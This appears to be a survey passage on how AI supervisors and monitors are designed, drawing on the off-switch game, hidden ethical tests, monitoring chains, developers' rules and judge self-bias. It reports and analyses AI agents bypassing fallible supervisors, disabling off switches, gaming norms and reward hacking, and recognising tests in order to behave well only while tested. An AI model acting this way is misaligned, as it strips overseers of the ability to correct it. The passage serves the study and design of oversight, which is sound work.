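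The 2023 version of Jiminy no longer relies on a single ranking of values or stakeholders. Liao and colleagues compare the stakeholders to independent countries under international law, none of which stands above the others. They also reject majority voting and a rule that the law always wins, and remark that nobody would buy a device that reported every offence its user committed. If the stakeholders' norms all recommend the same available option, Jiminy returns that option. Otherwise, it tries three methods in turn:

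1. It compares the stakeholders' arguments, since the way they relate may already resolve the dilemma.
2. It combines the stakeholders' norms, which can produce arguments that no single stakeholder could have made.
3. If the dilemma remains, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in that context.

A smart speaker example shows how combining norms produces a new argument. The speaker stores what it hears and picks up signs of a grave danger to society. Under one of the manufacturer's norms, the speaker should then collect data without the user's permission. Under another, a company registered in Norway counts as doing business legally there. A legal norm requires anyone doing business legally in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.

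The law's norms include the GDPR, and the manufacturer's norms establish that it does business in Norway. Only the two sets combined imply that the manufacturer must comply with the GDPR. This conclusion conflicts with the manufacturer's policy of collecting data without permission, so Jiminy may still need a priority rule to choose between them. For example, the rule could give the law priority on data protection and the household priority on what happens inside the home.

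The user's own norms conflict in this case too, since one requires the speaker to protect privacy and another requires it to report grave dangers to the authorities. A supervisor that adopted the user's ethics would still face a dilemma.

Jiminy's recommendations are easy to explain because people can trace which argument defeated which. Stakeholders can also scrutinize each other's norms. But they have to foresee sensitive situations and write norms for them in advance, since they can't all be available when a decision is due. Liao and colleagues also accept that the process can end in a tie.

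Whoever writes the priority rules has great power over the result, much like whoever may transfer authority over the aircraft. A manufacturer that wrote them could let every other stakeholder contribute norms and still win each conflict that reached the last step. The rules therefore need an author the stakeholders accept, and Jiminy's process of argument cannot determine who that should be.

### When an agent has reason to accept correction

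An agent that can resist its supervisor has to decide whether to give way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice for a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off.

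Let U be the action's value to the human, which is positive if the action is good and negative if it is bad. Switching off has a value of 0. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible, its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is the value of deferring to the human minus the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. The robot should defer when Δ is positive.

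A human who never errs allows every good action and stops every bad one. The robot then loses nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and it gains if it thinks the action might be good or bad. It should therefore leave its off switch intact even if it is highly confident that the action is good.

Real supervisors make mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so switching off is better. If the supervisor gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

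0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This exceeds 0 as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%. The robot can gain from a rather poor supervisor because it doesn't know what to do itself. But a supervisor that tossed a coin would be useless, since deferring to it would be worth −1.

The result changes as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is the best option if |
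|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | e is below about 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | e is below about 9.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never, though it ties with acting if e is 0 |

By this calculation, a robot that is 95% confident should bypass a supervisor that errs 10% of the time, and a robot that is certain should bypass any supervisor that might stop it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that disobedience is sometimes right. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

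Supervisors can also be modelled as erring less often when more is at stake. This strengthens the case for deferring to them, since most of their mistakes then do little harm. But the assumption may not hold for an ethical supervisor, because serious misconduct can be harder to recognise than a small fault, especially if the supervised agent hides it.

#### What the calculation leaves out

The robot may be overconfident. Suppose it is 95% confident, but actions like this one turn out well only 60% of the time, and its supervisor errs 20% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 7.4, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth −2 on average and deferring 3.2. The robot's arithmetic is correct, but its overconfidence leads to a choice that is worse by 5.2 points on average. It could make a similar error by underestimating its supervisor.

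The robot does best when its uncertainty about what the human wants matches the evidence, so a designer cannot solve this problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too much uncertainty is less valuable to the human, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also warn that if the robot has other ways to learn what the human wants, it may disable its off switch first and find out afterwards.

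Two later papers on the off-switch game reach related conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. A robot has less incentive to accept being switched off if it is too sure of what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who signals a preference and a robot that uses the signal to estimate the human's values. It proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The result also covers outcomes with several dimensions that can't be reduced to one number.

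That proof requires uncertainty, but uncertainty alone isn't enough. The robot in the example above is only 95% confident, yet it still bypasses a supervisor with a 10% error rate.

A more basic limitation of the game is that the robot and the human want the same thing. The human's decision is useful to the robot because it contains information about what is good for the human. This fits a disagreement about facts, including what the human prefers, but not the aircraft case. There, the operator's decision to crash on the village shows that the operator wants to save relatives but gives the agent no information about how to minimise casualties. If an agent has its own values and doubts its supervisor's, the game gives it no reason to defer, however reliable the supervisor is.

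### Whether robots should be obedient

A supervisor may give orders as well as stop actions. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to learn what the human wants. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does what its current estimate of the human's preferences recommends. Milli and colleagues define two measures:

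- obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order;
- autonomy advantage is the extra value the robot expects to achieve over following the order.

A robot that always obeys carries out mistaken orders along with good ones, so it can do no better than the orders it is given. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot always obeys only if the human always gives the best orders. When the human is fallible, a robot with an accurate model can do better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns from the human's orders, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the best ones. The worse the orders, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn from them.

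This argument for disobedience assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots with incorrect models, which chose among ten actions whose value depended on ten features. If the robot's model included irrelevant features, it was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. If the model lacked relevant features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a blindly obedient one.

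The feature missing from a monitor's model can be a moral value. Suppose the diabetes monitor's model includes health and honesty but not privacy, and a nurse orders it not to mention the patient's diet in front of his family. The model assigns no benefit to silence, so the monitor treats the order as a mistake and speaks. It will be most confident in cases like this, because its calculation omits the value that counts against its action.

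Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect when a robot's model is missing something. Their robot infers the preferences that would make the human's orders most likely. If its model is adequate, it should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. They therefore made the robot obey ten orders and check whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it would often have disobeyed, the robot inferred that its model lacked something and went on obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

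A designer could use the same test on an ethical agent. If the agent objects to many ordinary instructions from a supervisor who is usually sensible, the agent's values are probably at fault. The test gives less protection against a rare case that doesn't come up during the trial period, such as the nurse's order.

Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until designers can trust their models. This advice concerns a human and a robot with a shared goal. Obeying a malicious supervisor can do as much harm as disobeying a good one, so whether the advice applies depends on who the supervisor is.

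### Developers' rules for models that monitor others

Anthropic's constitution sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Under the version published in January 2026, a Claude model asked to evaluate or monitor other models, including its own copies and successors, should do so as instructed and without special leniency. It should also report dangerous behaviour by any AI system, itself included, to its principals, whether or not they have asked.

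A Claude model may disagree with an instruction and refuse to help with something it judges sufficiently unethical. The constitution compares this to conscientious objection. The model must refuse openly, and it may not deceive its principals, secretly do poor work, or resist being shut down or retrained.

The constitution is stricter about reports to outsiders. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe human misconduct to an outside body without permission, once it has exhausted other options. But for now Anthropic wants Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because it thinks Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports from AI systems.

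The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product with the model, then the user's. A model should refuse an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one, and it may pursue only goals that follow from instructions it has properly received. The Spec expressly excludes acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. A developer can therefore instruct a model to flag another agent's violations, but the model should not take on that role without being instructed to.

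Under the Model Spec's chain of command, text that reaches a model through a tool has no authority by default. If a supervisor's objection arrives this way, the supervised model should treat it as information and need not obey it. A developer who wants the supervisor to have authority over the supervised agent has to say so in the instructions.

Of the four policies, both companies mainly want a supervising model to enforce an institution's code. Anthropic also gives the model a standing duty to escalate within the chain of authority. Both companies let the model refuse, but neither lets it go outside that chain to impose its own ethics on others. Anthropic also does not let a Claude model keep control on the grounds that it is closer to the case. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should not resist correction even when it is confident the correction is wrong.

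Anthropic wants the model to prioritize accepting correction however certain it is. This departs from the off-switch game, where a sufficiently confident robot bypasses a fallible human. A developer might want this rule because a model with bad values or poor judgement may be just as sure of itself as a good one. The drawback is that a model will sometimes have to give way when it is right.

The ban on outside reports has a similar drawback. Suppose a model that monitors a company's other agents discovers that an executive has told one of them to falsify safety records. The monitor can report this to its principals and refuse to help conceal it. If the executive is the principal who receives the report, the falsification may continue. A human employee in the same position could go to a regulator, and many people would say they should.

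False alarms are the best argument for the ban. If the supervisor in the earlier example, where violations were rare, sent every alarm to the police, about 96% of its reports would accuse somebody wrongly. An internal reviewer can dismiss a false alarm quietly, but a police report can harm an innocent person before anyone has checked it. This is a reason to send reports to someone who can investigate them, but that person could work outside the company. An institution could authorise the supervisor in advance to send certain reports to an independent body, so that it could report its own principal's wrongdoing without breaking its rules.

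## Where to place a supervisor and who checks it

A designer can build a supervisor into the agent it watches, run it as a separate agent, or leave the supervision to an outside institution such as a regulator. Placement affects what the supervisor can see, how fast it can act and who can alter it. In every case, someone also has to notice when the supervisor fails.

### Inside the agent, beside it or outside it

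The Bristol robots' consequence engine and the Jiminy advisor both work inside the agent. A module there can read the agent's beliefs, goals and options directly and check an action before the agent carries it out.

The drawback is that such a module often relies on the agent's own picture of the world. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, imagine an autonomous car that tries to reach its destinations as early as possible. The car has to slow down when it recognises pedestrians waiting at a junction, so it gradually learns not to recognise them. A built-in supervisor that read the car's list of nearby pedestrians would then find nobody in danger.

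Dyoub and colleagues made their chat supervisor a separate layer for several engineering reasons. People can verify the layer independently of the agent's ordinary work, adapt it when circumstances change, run more than one version alongside the same agent, and reuse it with other agents. The layer also holds all the data behind a verdict, so it can justify the verdict to a person. Dyoub and colleagues did not compare their layer with a built-in module, so these advantages are expected rather than measured.

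A separate supervisor can also watch several agents at once. Gosmar and Dahl point out that an agent in a shared conversation sees only its own part and cannot detect collusion among the others. If every agent had to protect itself, each vendor would also have to build its own checks, and their quality would vary. But Gosmar and Dahl's test covered only single messages and short conversations, so it doesn't show that a Sentinel can find collusion.

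Gosmar and Dahl describe three basic positions for a separate supervisor, which a designer can combine:

- A sidecar runs next to one agent and intercepts what that agent sends and receives. It adds little delay, but every agent needs its own.
- A proxy is a gateway that all messages must pass through. It can block messages and keep a central log, but it slows the conversation, and if it fails, everything behind it may stop.
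- A continuous listener, like the Sentinel they tested, has the widest view and adds no delay, but it can react only after delivery.

Routing messages through a gateway may add very little time. Gosmar and Dahl cite measurements of a similar system in which the message protocol added about 7.2 milliseconds per handover, or 0.11% of the total running time. The language models took up almost all the rest. A designer who wants a fast supervisor therefore probably has more to gain from changing how it judges messages than from changing where it receives them.

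A separate supervisor usually has less information than the agent it monitors, as with the supervisor that reads a care robot's log but can't see the patient's pain. It is also only as independent as the people who control it. If the company that runs a sales agent also runs its supervisor, the company can relax the standard whenever the supervisor blocks too many sales, and a single edit can be enough to do this, as the Superego's poem instruction showed.

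An outside institution depends less on the operator's goodwill. It can compare agents from many companies, and the operator cannot quietly rewrite its rules. But it works slowly, often learns of a violation only after the harm, and relies on records that the operator supplies. It is too slow to supervise a robot that acts many times a minute, though it can set the standard and audit the robot's supervisor.

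### Open standards and hidden tests

A supervised agent that knows the standard can plan to comply with it and contest a mistaken verdict. If the standard is secret, the agent has to infer the rules from its punishments, and outsiders cannot tell whether the supervisor applied them correctly. If the supervised agent is a person, punishing them for breaking a rule they had no way to know is also unfair.

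An agent that knows the exact wording of a published standard can look for gaps in it. The simulated taxi waited until evening to escape a speed limit. Alcaraz compares such norm avoidance to reward hacking, in which an agent collects a high reward without doing what its designer wanted. A vaguer standard would make gaps harder to exploit, but it would also be harder to comply with honestly.

Arnold and Scheutz are concerned with systems whose inner workings nobody can read. Other researchers had proposed emergency stop buttons for such systems, but a button is useful only after somebody has noticed a violation, and by then the harm may be done. Arnold and Scheutz want to find out what the agent would do before it does it. Their "ethical core" runs on the same machine as the agent but underneath the agent's software, where the agent can neither detect nor change it. It tests the agent as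 follows:

1. At a random moment, the core matches a simulation to what the agent's sensors are receiving.
2. It copies the agent and starts the copy in the simulation. The original carries on with its work and receives no sign of the test.
3. It confronts the copy with an ethically difficult situation for which the core already has a correct response.
4. If the copy responds correctly, the core shuts it down and the original continues. If not, the core stops both, and a simple backup controller brings the robot to a state in which somebody can safely switch it off.

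One example is a rescue robot that earns credit for reporting wounded people. It may learn that it can earn more by wounding healthy people and reporting them. If the copy attacks somebody in the simulation, the core can stop the robot before it attacks anyone in the real world.

The test has to be secret because an agent that recognises it can behave well only while it is being tested. Arnold and Scheutz refer to Volkswagen, whose engineers made cars detect an emissions test from how the accelerator was pressed and pollute less during it.

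#### Objections to hidden tests

Arnold and Scheutz concede that passing a test doesn't guarantee that an agent is ethical. An agent that would act badly in one scenario out of 100 has about a 60% chance of passing 50 random tests (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). The scenarios also have to resemble the situations the agent will face, including in difficulty. Arnold and Scheutz don't yet have a method for harm that is slow to appear, or for dividing responsibility when several agents contribute to it.

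They argue that an agent could hardly fake its way through the tests, because a computer can easily generate a dilemma together with its solution, while finding the solution from the dilemma alone is hard. This argument is weak because an agent can recognise a test without solving it. A care robot that meets three textbook dilemmas in a week could suspect that it is being tested. Also, if the solutions are that hard to find, well-behaved agents will fail too.

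The chance that a good agent will be wrongly failed at least once grows with each test. Suppose it has a 1% chance of failing any one test by mistake. If the core tests it every day and stops it after the first failure, the agent has about a 97% chance of being stopped within a year (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵). A failed test should usually lead to a second test or a human review before a permanent shutdown. Arnold and Scheutz suggest saving the failed copy for analysis, so that a reviewer could examine what it did and perhaps ask it why.

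Arnold and Scheutz would prefer to verify an agent whose ethical rules are explicit, but they propose hidden tests for systems that nobody can verify. They leave open who should write the scenarios and oversee the core, although whoever does this decides what counts as ethical.

A designer can combine an open standard with hidden tests. An institution can publish the code, announce that tests take place, and keep only their timing and content secret, just as drivers know the speed limit but not where the police will measure their speed. The agent can then comply with the rules and argue about them, but it can't prepare for a particular test.

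### Hurwicz and the ring of guards

If an agent needs a supervisor because it might do wrong, the supervisor may need one for the same reason, and so on without end. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) takes this problem from the Roman author Juvenal, who thought it pointless for husbands to put their wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards either. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

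Hurwicz thinks Juvenal was too pessimistic, because many rules are enforced reasonably well. One of his ways out of the regress is to arrange the guards in a ring. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2, so three guards are enough for every guard to be watched.

Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, restates the ring with three agents. A acts, B monitors A, C monitors B's monitoring of A, and A monitors C's monitoring of B. A can therefore retaliate by reporting C if C demands that B be strict with A, so all three may prefer to leave one another alone.

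Hurwicz says that the ring of guards works if watching a guard makes that guard truthful. A sceptic would question this assumption, and Hurwicz offers no formal analysis of when it holds.

He also describes ways to end the regress without a ring:

- A physical device can enforce a rule without a guard, like the spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit.
- Some people have ethical standards that rule out corruption, and enough power or respect to restrain others. Hurwicz calls them intervenors.
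- Voters can dismiss officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates. The lowest-level guards also watch the voters, so this is a ring with a very large number of people in it.
- Self-interest can be enough. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and shared them with their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Higher judicial officials set up a sting operation, which led to arrests and advanced their own careers.

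The device has a counterpart in software. If an agent has no permission to open patients' records, nobody needs to watch whether it opens them. This works only for misconduct that somebody foresaw and that a simple restriction can prevent.

### Whether monitoring can work without ethical agents

Hurwicz believes in intervenors but thinks that enforcement can succeed without them. Strulovici tests this with a mathematical model in which investigators try to establish a fact, such as whether an athlete took a banned substance. He makes four main assumptions:

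- The investigators act one after another, and each makes a public report.
- Searching for evidence costs something, even if very little. An investigator can also skip the search and report anything.
- Nobody else ever reveals the truth.
- The investigators are not ethical, which here means that their rewards depend on what everyone reports and never on the truth itself.

The result depends on whether the evidence can run out. Suppose a doping agency has two blood samples from an athlete, and each test uses one up. No sample will remain to contradict the laboratory that receives the second one, so it can report whatever suits it and has no reason to pay for the test. The first laboratory knows that the second report won't depend on the blood, so it gains nothing from an honest result and doesn't run its test either.

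Adding more samples doesn't help if the number is finite. With 1,000 samples, somebody could eventually hold the last one and would have no reason to test it. The investigator before them would then have no reason to be honest, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier investigator, back to the first. Strulovici calls this a paradox because the prospect of running out makes the investigation fail, even though nobody uses a single sample.

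He proves that when evidence is likely enough to run out, no system of rewards within fixed limits gets even one investigator to look for it. This holds even if an honest planner designs the rewards and always pays them.

Monitoring can work without ethical agents if the evidence never runs out, as with a mathematical proof that anyone can reread or an electron that anyone can measure again. The planner can then reward investigators whose reports are confirmed by later findings and punish the others, with larger rewards for surprising reports that prove right. If the rewards and punishments are large enough, the investigators can establish the truth almost as precisely as the planner wants.

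One ethical investigator can also keep the others in a chain honest when evidence runs out. If everybody knows that an honest investigator will come later, the planner can compare earlier reports with that investigator's. Even a small chance of honesty may be enough if the rewards are increased to match, by a factor of roughly 100 for a 1% chance. The other investigators have to believe in that chance, however, because an honest investigator whom they all expect to lie gives them no reason to tell the truth.

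#### Bribes along the chain

Investigators can also check one another's work instead of the original fact. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain in which one agent may commit a crime, a monitor may investigate and accuse that agent, a second monitor may investigate whether the accusation was honest, and so on. A monitor who discovers wrongdoing can take a bribe to hide it.

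To prevent bribes, the reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as that person's fine. Otherwise the person can pay the monitor more than the reward but less than the fine, and both are better off. But a large reward tempts the monitor to accuse people without investigating. To prevent that, the fine for a false accusation must be larger than the reward. A second monitor who checks the first then needs a reward at least as large as this fine, so the rewards must grow with each additional monitor.

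Suppose an investigation costs 1, detects wrongdoing half the time, and can earn a reward of at most 10. Strulovici's formula then requires rewards to grow by at least about 5% at each level. Even if they start at 1, they will exceed 10 after about 45 levels. Ending the chain earlier doesn't help, because nobody checks the last monitor, who can therefore make accusations without investigating. The monitor before knows this and has no reason to investigate either.

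Strulovici concludes that if neighbouring monitors can strike such deals, honest monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. In the basic model, the chain of investigations ends when a monitor reports finding nothing. The result still holds if others investigate that monitor too, as long as investigations detect less than half of the wrongdoing.

### Planted violations

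In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) proposes a way to check a monitor without adding another above it. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the money in the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he still has no reason to count.

Ann therefore secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can be sure of his wage only if he counts the money.

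Rahman works out the payments for a similar case, in which an owner employs a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. On some days, the owner secretly tells Friday not to work. If this happens on one day in ten and checking takes effort worth 1 to Robinson, the owner pays him about 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting idleness. Robinson then earns 2 on average if he checks, or 1 after subtracting the effort. He also earns 1 on average if he doesn't check and always gives the same report, so he has no reason to prefer either. If the owner raises both payments slightly, checking becomes the better choice.

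The fewer violations the owner plants, the larger the payment for correctly reporting each one must be. If the owner plants a violation on only one day in 1,000, the payment rises to 1,000. Each planted violation also loses a day of Friday's work, since Friday does nothing that day.

Many organisations already use planted violations. Rahman reports that the American transport security agency superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and that police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand in the wallets with all the money.

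Strulovici thinks the method suits repeated tasks well, but only if somebody can fake violations with little harm to society, the principal keeps its side of the agreement, and nobody colludes. Rahman himself acknowledges the problem of collusion. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked for, Robinson can report correctly without checking. The method also moves the problem of trust to the owner, who has to count the planted violations honestly.

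### Which assumptions carry over to artificial supervisors

A language model that supervises other agents earns no wage and doesn't get tired, so the economists' assumptions about effort and payment don't apply to it directly. They become relevant if its developers train it with rewards. A supervisor rewarded for every alarm could learn to raise alarms constantly, like Bob with a bonus for mismatches.

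Planted violations are useful even without any payment, because they measure how often a supervisor misses violations, which is otherwise hard to measure. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions and 10 violations, the supervisor missed one violation among the about 9,790 actions it did not flag. A person who read 100 of those actions at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. If the same person planted 100 violations, the supervisor would miss about 10 of them, showing a miss rate of about 10%.

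Planted violations have to resemble real ones, or the supervisor may catch only the planted ones. They also have to be harmless, so a tester can put an invented patient's record in an agent's message but should not leak a real one.

The risk of collusion also changes, because a supervised agent that the tester tells to misbehave might reveal the test in a message the supervisor reads. The tester can avoid this by inserting the violation into the log without telling the agent.

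Artificial supervisors have an advantage over Strulovici's laboratories because any number of them can read a copy of the same log without using it up. Engineers can also sometimes restore an agent to an earlier state and run it again, so much of the evidence about a software agent is reproducible. But Strulovici warns that even a video that people can watch repeatedly may be fabricated. If a log omits what a care robot did to a patient, every supervisor that reads it will reach the same wrong verdict.

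Many supervisors can also judge the same action at once instead of one after another. Strulovici discusses this arrangement for human investigators, who earn a reward if their reports match. He objects that the authority collecting the reports may have its own interest in the result, and that the investigators may agree on an answer in advance. Copies of one language model could give the same wrong answer without coordinating, so a match between them is weak evidence that the answer is right.

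### Leniency towards a model's own kind

A language model might also judge outputs more favourably if it, or a model from the same developer, produced them. Researchers have studied this mainly in models that grade the quality of answers. A simple comparison of grades is misleading, since a model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a trusted "gold" judgement of the same answer, and counts only the difference as bias.

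*Play Favorites* (2025) uses a statistical model to control for answer quality. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers higher than their quality justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-bias was about as large as a score difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it would matter mainly in close cases.

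Other studies found larger differences, or differences with no consistent direction. In *UDA* (2025), several models compared pairs of answers from the Arena Hard benchmark. Relative to the other judges, the models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% too low to 90% too high. On a second set of questions, they ranged from 21% too low to 56% too high. The other judges are the standard for these figures, so the figures could be wrong wherever those judges share a mistake.

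*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures favouritism within families. Large judges from three families compared the outputs of smaller models, and the study calculated

family preference = win rate under the family's own judge − average win rate under the other judges

The preference was +3.80 percentage points for Gemma and +2.63 for Llama, but −2.78 for Qwen. By contrast, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that Qwen-based models tended to favour one another. The preference was positive in 9 of the 12 pairings between them. Every model in the main test also favoured itself, though GPT-4o did so only slightly.

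Judges may favour answers from their own model family partly because those answers are familiar. Some researchers have linked self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge, and text like a model's own is usually predictable to it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) is designed to test whether predictability explains favouritism towards a judge's family. Its judges never score their own answers, which rules out favouritism towards themselves, and it records the probability each judge assigns to each answer.

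If familiarity is the cause, hiding the author's name will not remove the bias. *UDA* reports that showing real names reduced self-preference in large models but increased it in smaller ones, so neither hiding nor showing names is a safe general remedy.

The judges in these studies compared answers for quality, rather than deciding whether an agent broke an ethical rule. A judge that prefers a familiar style may still recognise a lie written in that style. Some of the judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are from 2024, and newer models may differ. The studies therefore don't settle whether a supervisor will favour agents from its own family. A designer can test this by planting the same violations in the logs of related and unrelated agents and comparing how many the supervisor reports. An instruction to show no special leniency, like the one in Anthropic's constitution, is worth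 testing in the same way.

### Why shared errors matter

Two supervisors from the same family can miss the same violations even if neither shows any favouritism, because they may have learned the same mistakes. Suppose each supervisor misses 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of the violations that the first missed, so together they miss 1%. If their errors are identical, the second catches nothing that the first missed, so together they still miss 10%.

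Most pairs will be somewhere in between. If m is the share that each supervisor misses and r is the correlation between their misses (0 if independent, 1 if identical), then

share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The same formula works for false alarms. The table assumes that each supervisor also flags 2% of acceptable actions, and that an alarm from either one counts.

| Correlation between errors | Violations both miss, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 1,000 acceptable actions |
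|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | about 40 |
| 0.3 | 37 | about 34 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 | 20 |

If either of two supervisors can stop an action, supervisors with different errors catch more violations but also raise more false alarms. If the designer instead requires both to agree before an action is stopped, two independent supervisors would miss 19% of violations, because either one could let a violation through, but they would hardly ever both flag the same harmless action.

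Pairing the best supervisor with a weaker one can catch more violations than pairing it with a copy of itself. If the first supervisor misses 10% of violations and the second misses 30%, the pair misses only 3%, provided their errors are independent. But supervisors that work differently can still miss the same violations. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, the text patterns worked quite differently from Gemma but caught nothing that Gemma had missed. The designer needs to know how many of one supervisor's misses the other catches, and can measure this by planting violations.

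A model from another developer may make different errors, but both models will still be wrong if they read the same false log. Giving the second supervisor different evidence may help more. For example, one supervisor could read a care robot's log while the other receives complaints from patients.

### Human review and records

Strulovici's results are a reason to keep a person in the arrangement, preferably one who cares whether the verdicts are true and not just whether they match. This person can't read everything, so their time is best spent on alarms with serious consequences, cases where the supervisors disagree, and planted violations, which can expose errors that all the supervisors share. A reviewer who works for the operator may still have a reason to find nothing, so an outside institution could review a sample.

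Reviewers need records of what the supervised agent proposed, what the supervisor saw and decided, and which version of the code applied. The records should include actions the supervisor allowed, because a log of alarms alone would omit the violations it missed. Another party should hold a second copy in case the operator alters or deletes the first. Gosmar and Dahl recommend tamper-resistant logs with personal details removed. Removing these details reduces the loss of privacy for monitored people, but it can also destroy evidence, for instance when the violation was the disclosure of those details.

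| Design choice | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Placement: module inside the agent | It can read the agent's beliefs and options and check actions before they happen | It may share the agent's false picture of the world, and one developer controls both |
| Placement: separate agent | People can test, replace and reuse it, and it can watch several agents | It sees less of the agent's reasons, and whoever controls it can weaken it |
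| Placement: outside institution | The operator cannot quietly change its rules | It is slow and depends on the operator's records |
| Openness: published standard | Agents can comply and contest verdicts | Agents can look for gaps in the wording |
| Openness: hidden tests | They can reveal how an agent acts when it expects no test | The agent may recognise a test, and a wrongful failure is harder to contest |
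| Number: one supervisor | It is cheap and gives a single verdict | Nothing catches its misses |
| Number: several supervisors with different errors | They miss fewer violations if any one can raise an alarm | They cost more, raise more false alarms and need a rule for disagreements |
| Human review: alarms and disagreements | A person can correct false alarms and judge unclear cases | It takes time and overlooks violations that every supervisor missed |
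| Human review: planted violations | It measures what the supervisors miss | Somebody must invent realistic, harmless violations and keep them secret |
| Records: full logs with a copy held elsewhere | Others can check a verdict again later | They take up storage and expose monitored people |
| Records: alarms only, without personal details | They protect privacy better | Nobody can find the misses, and the missing details may be the evidence |
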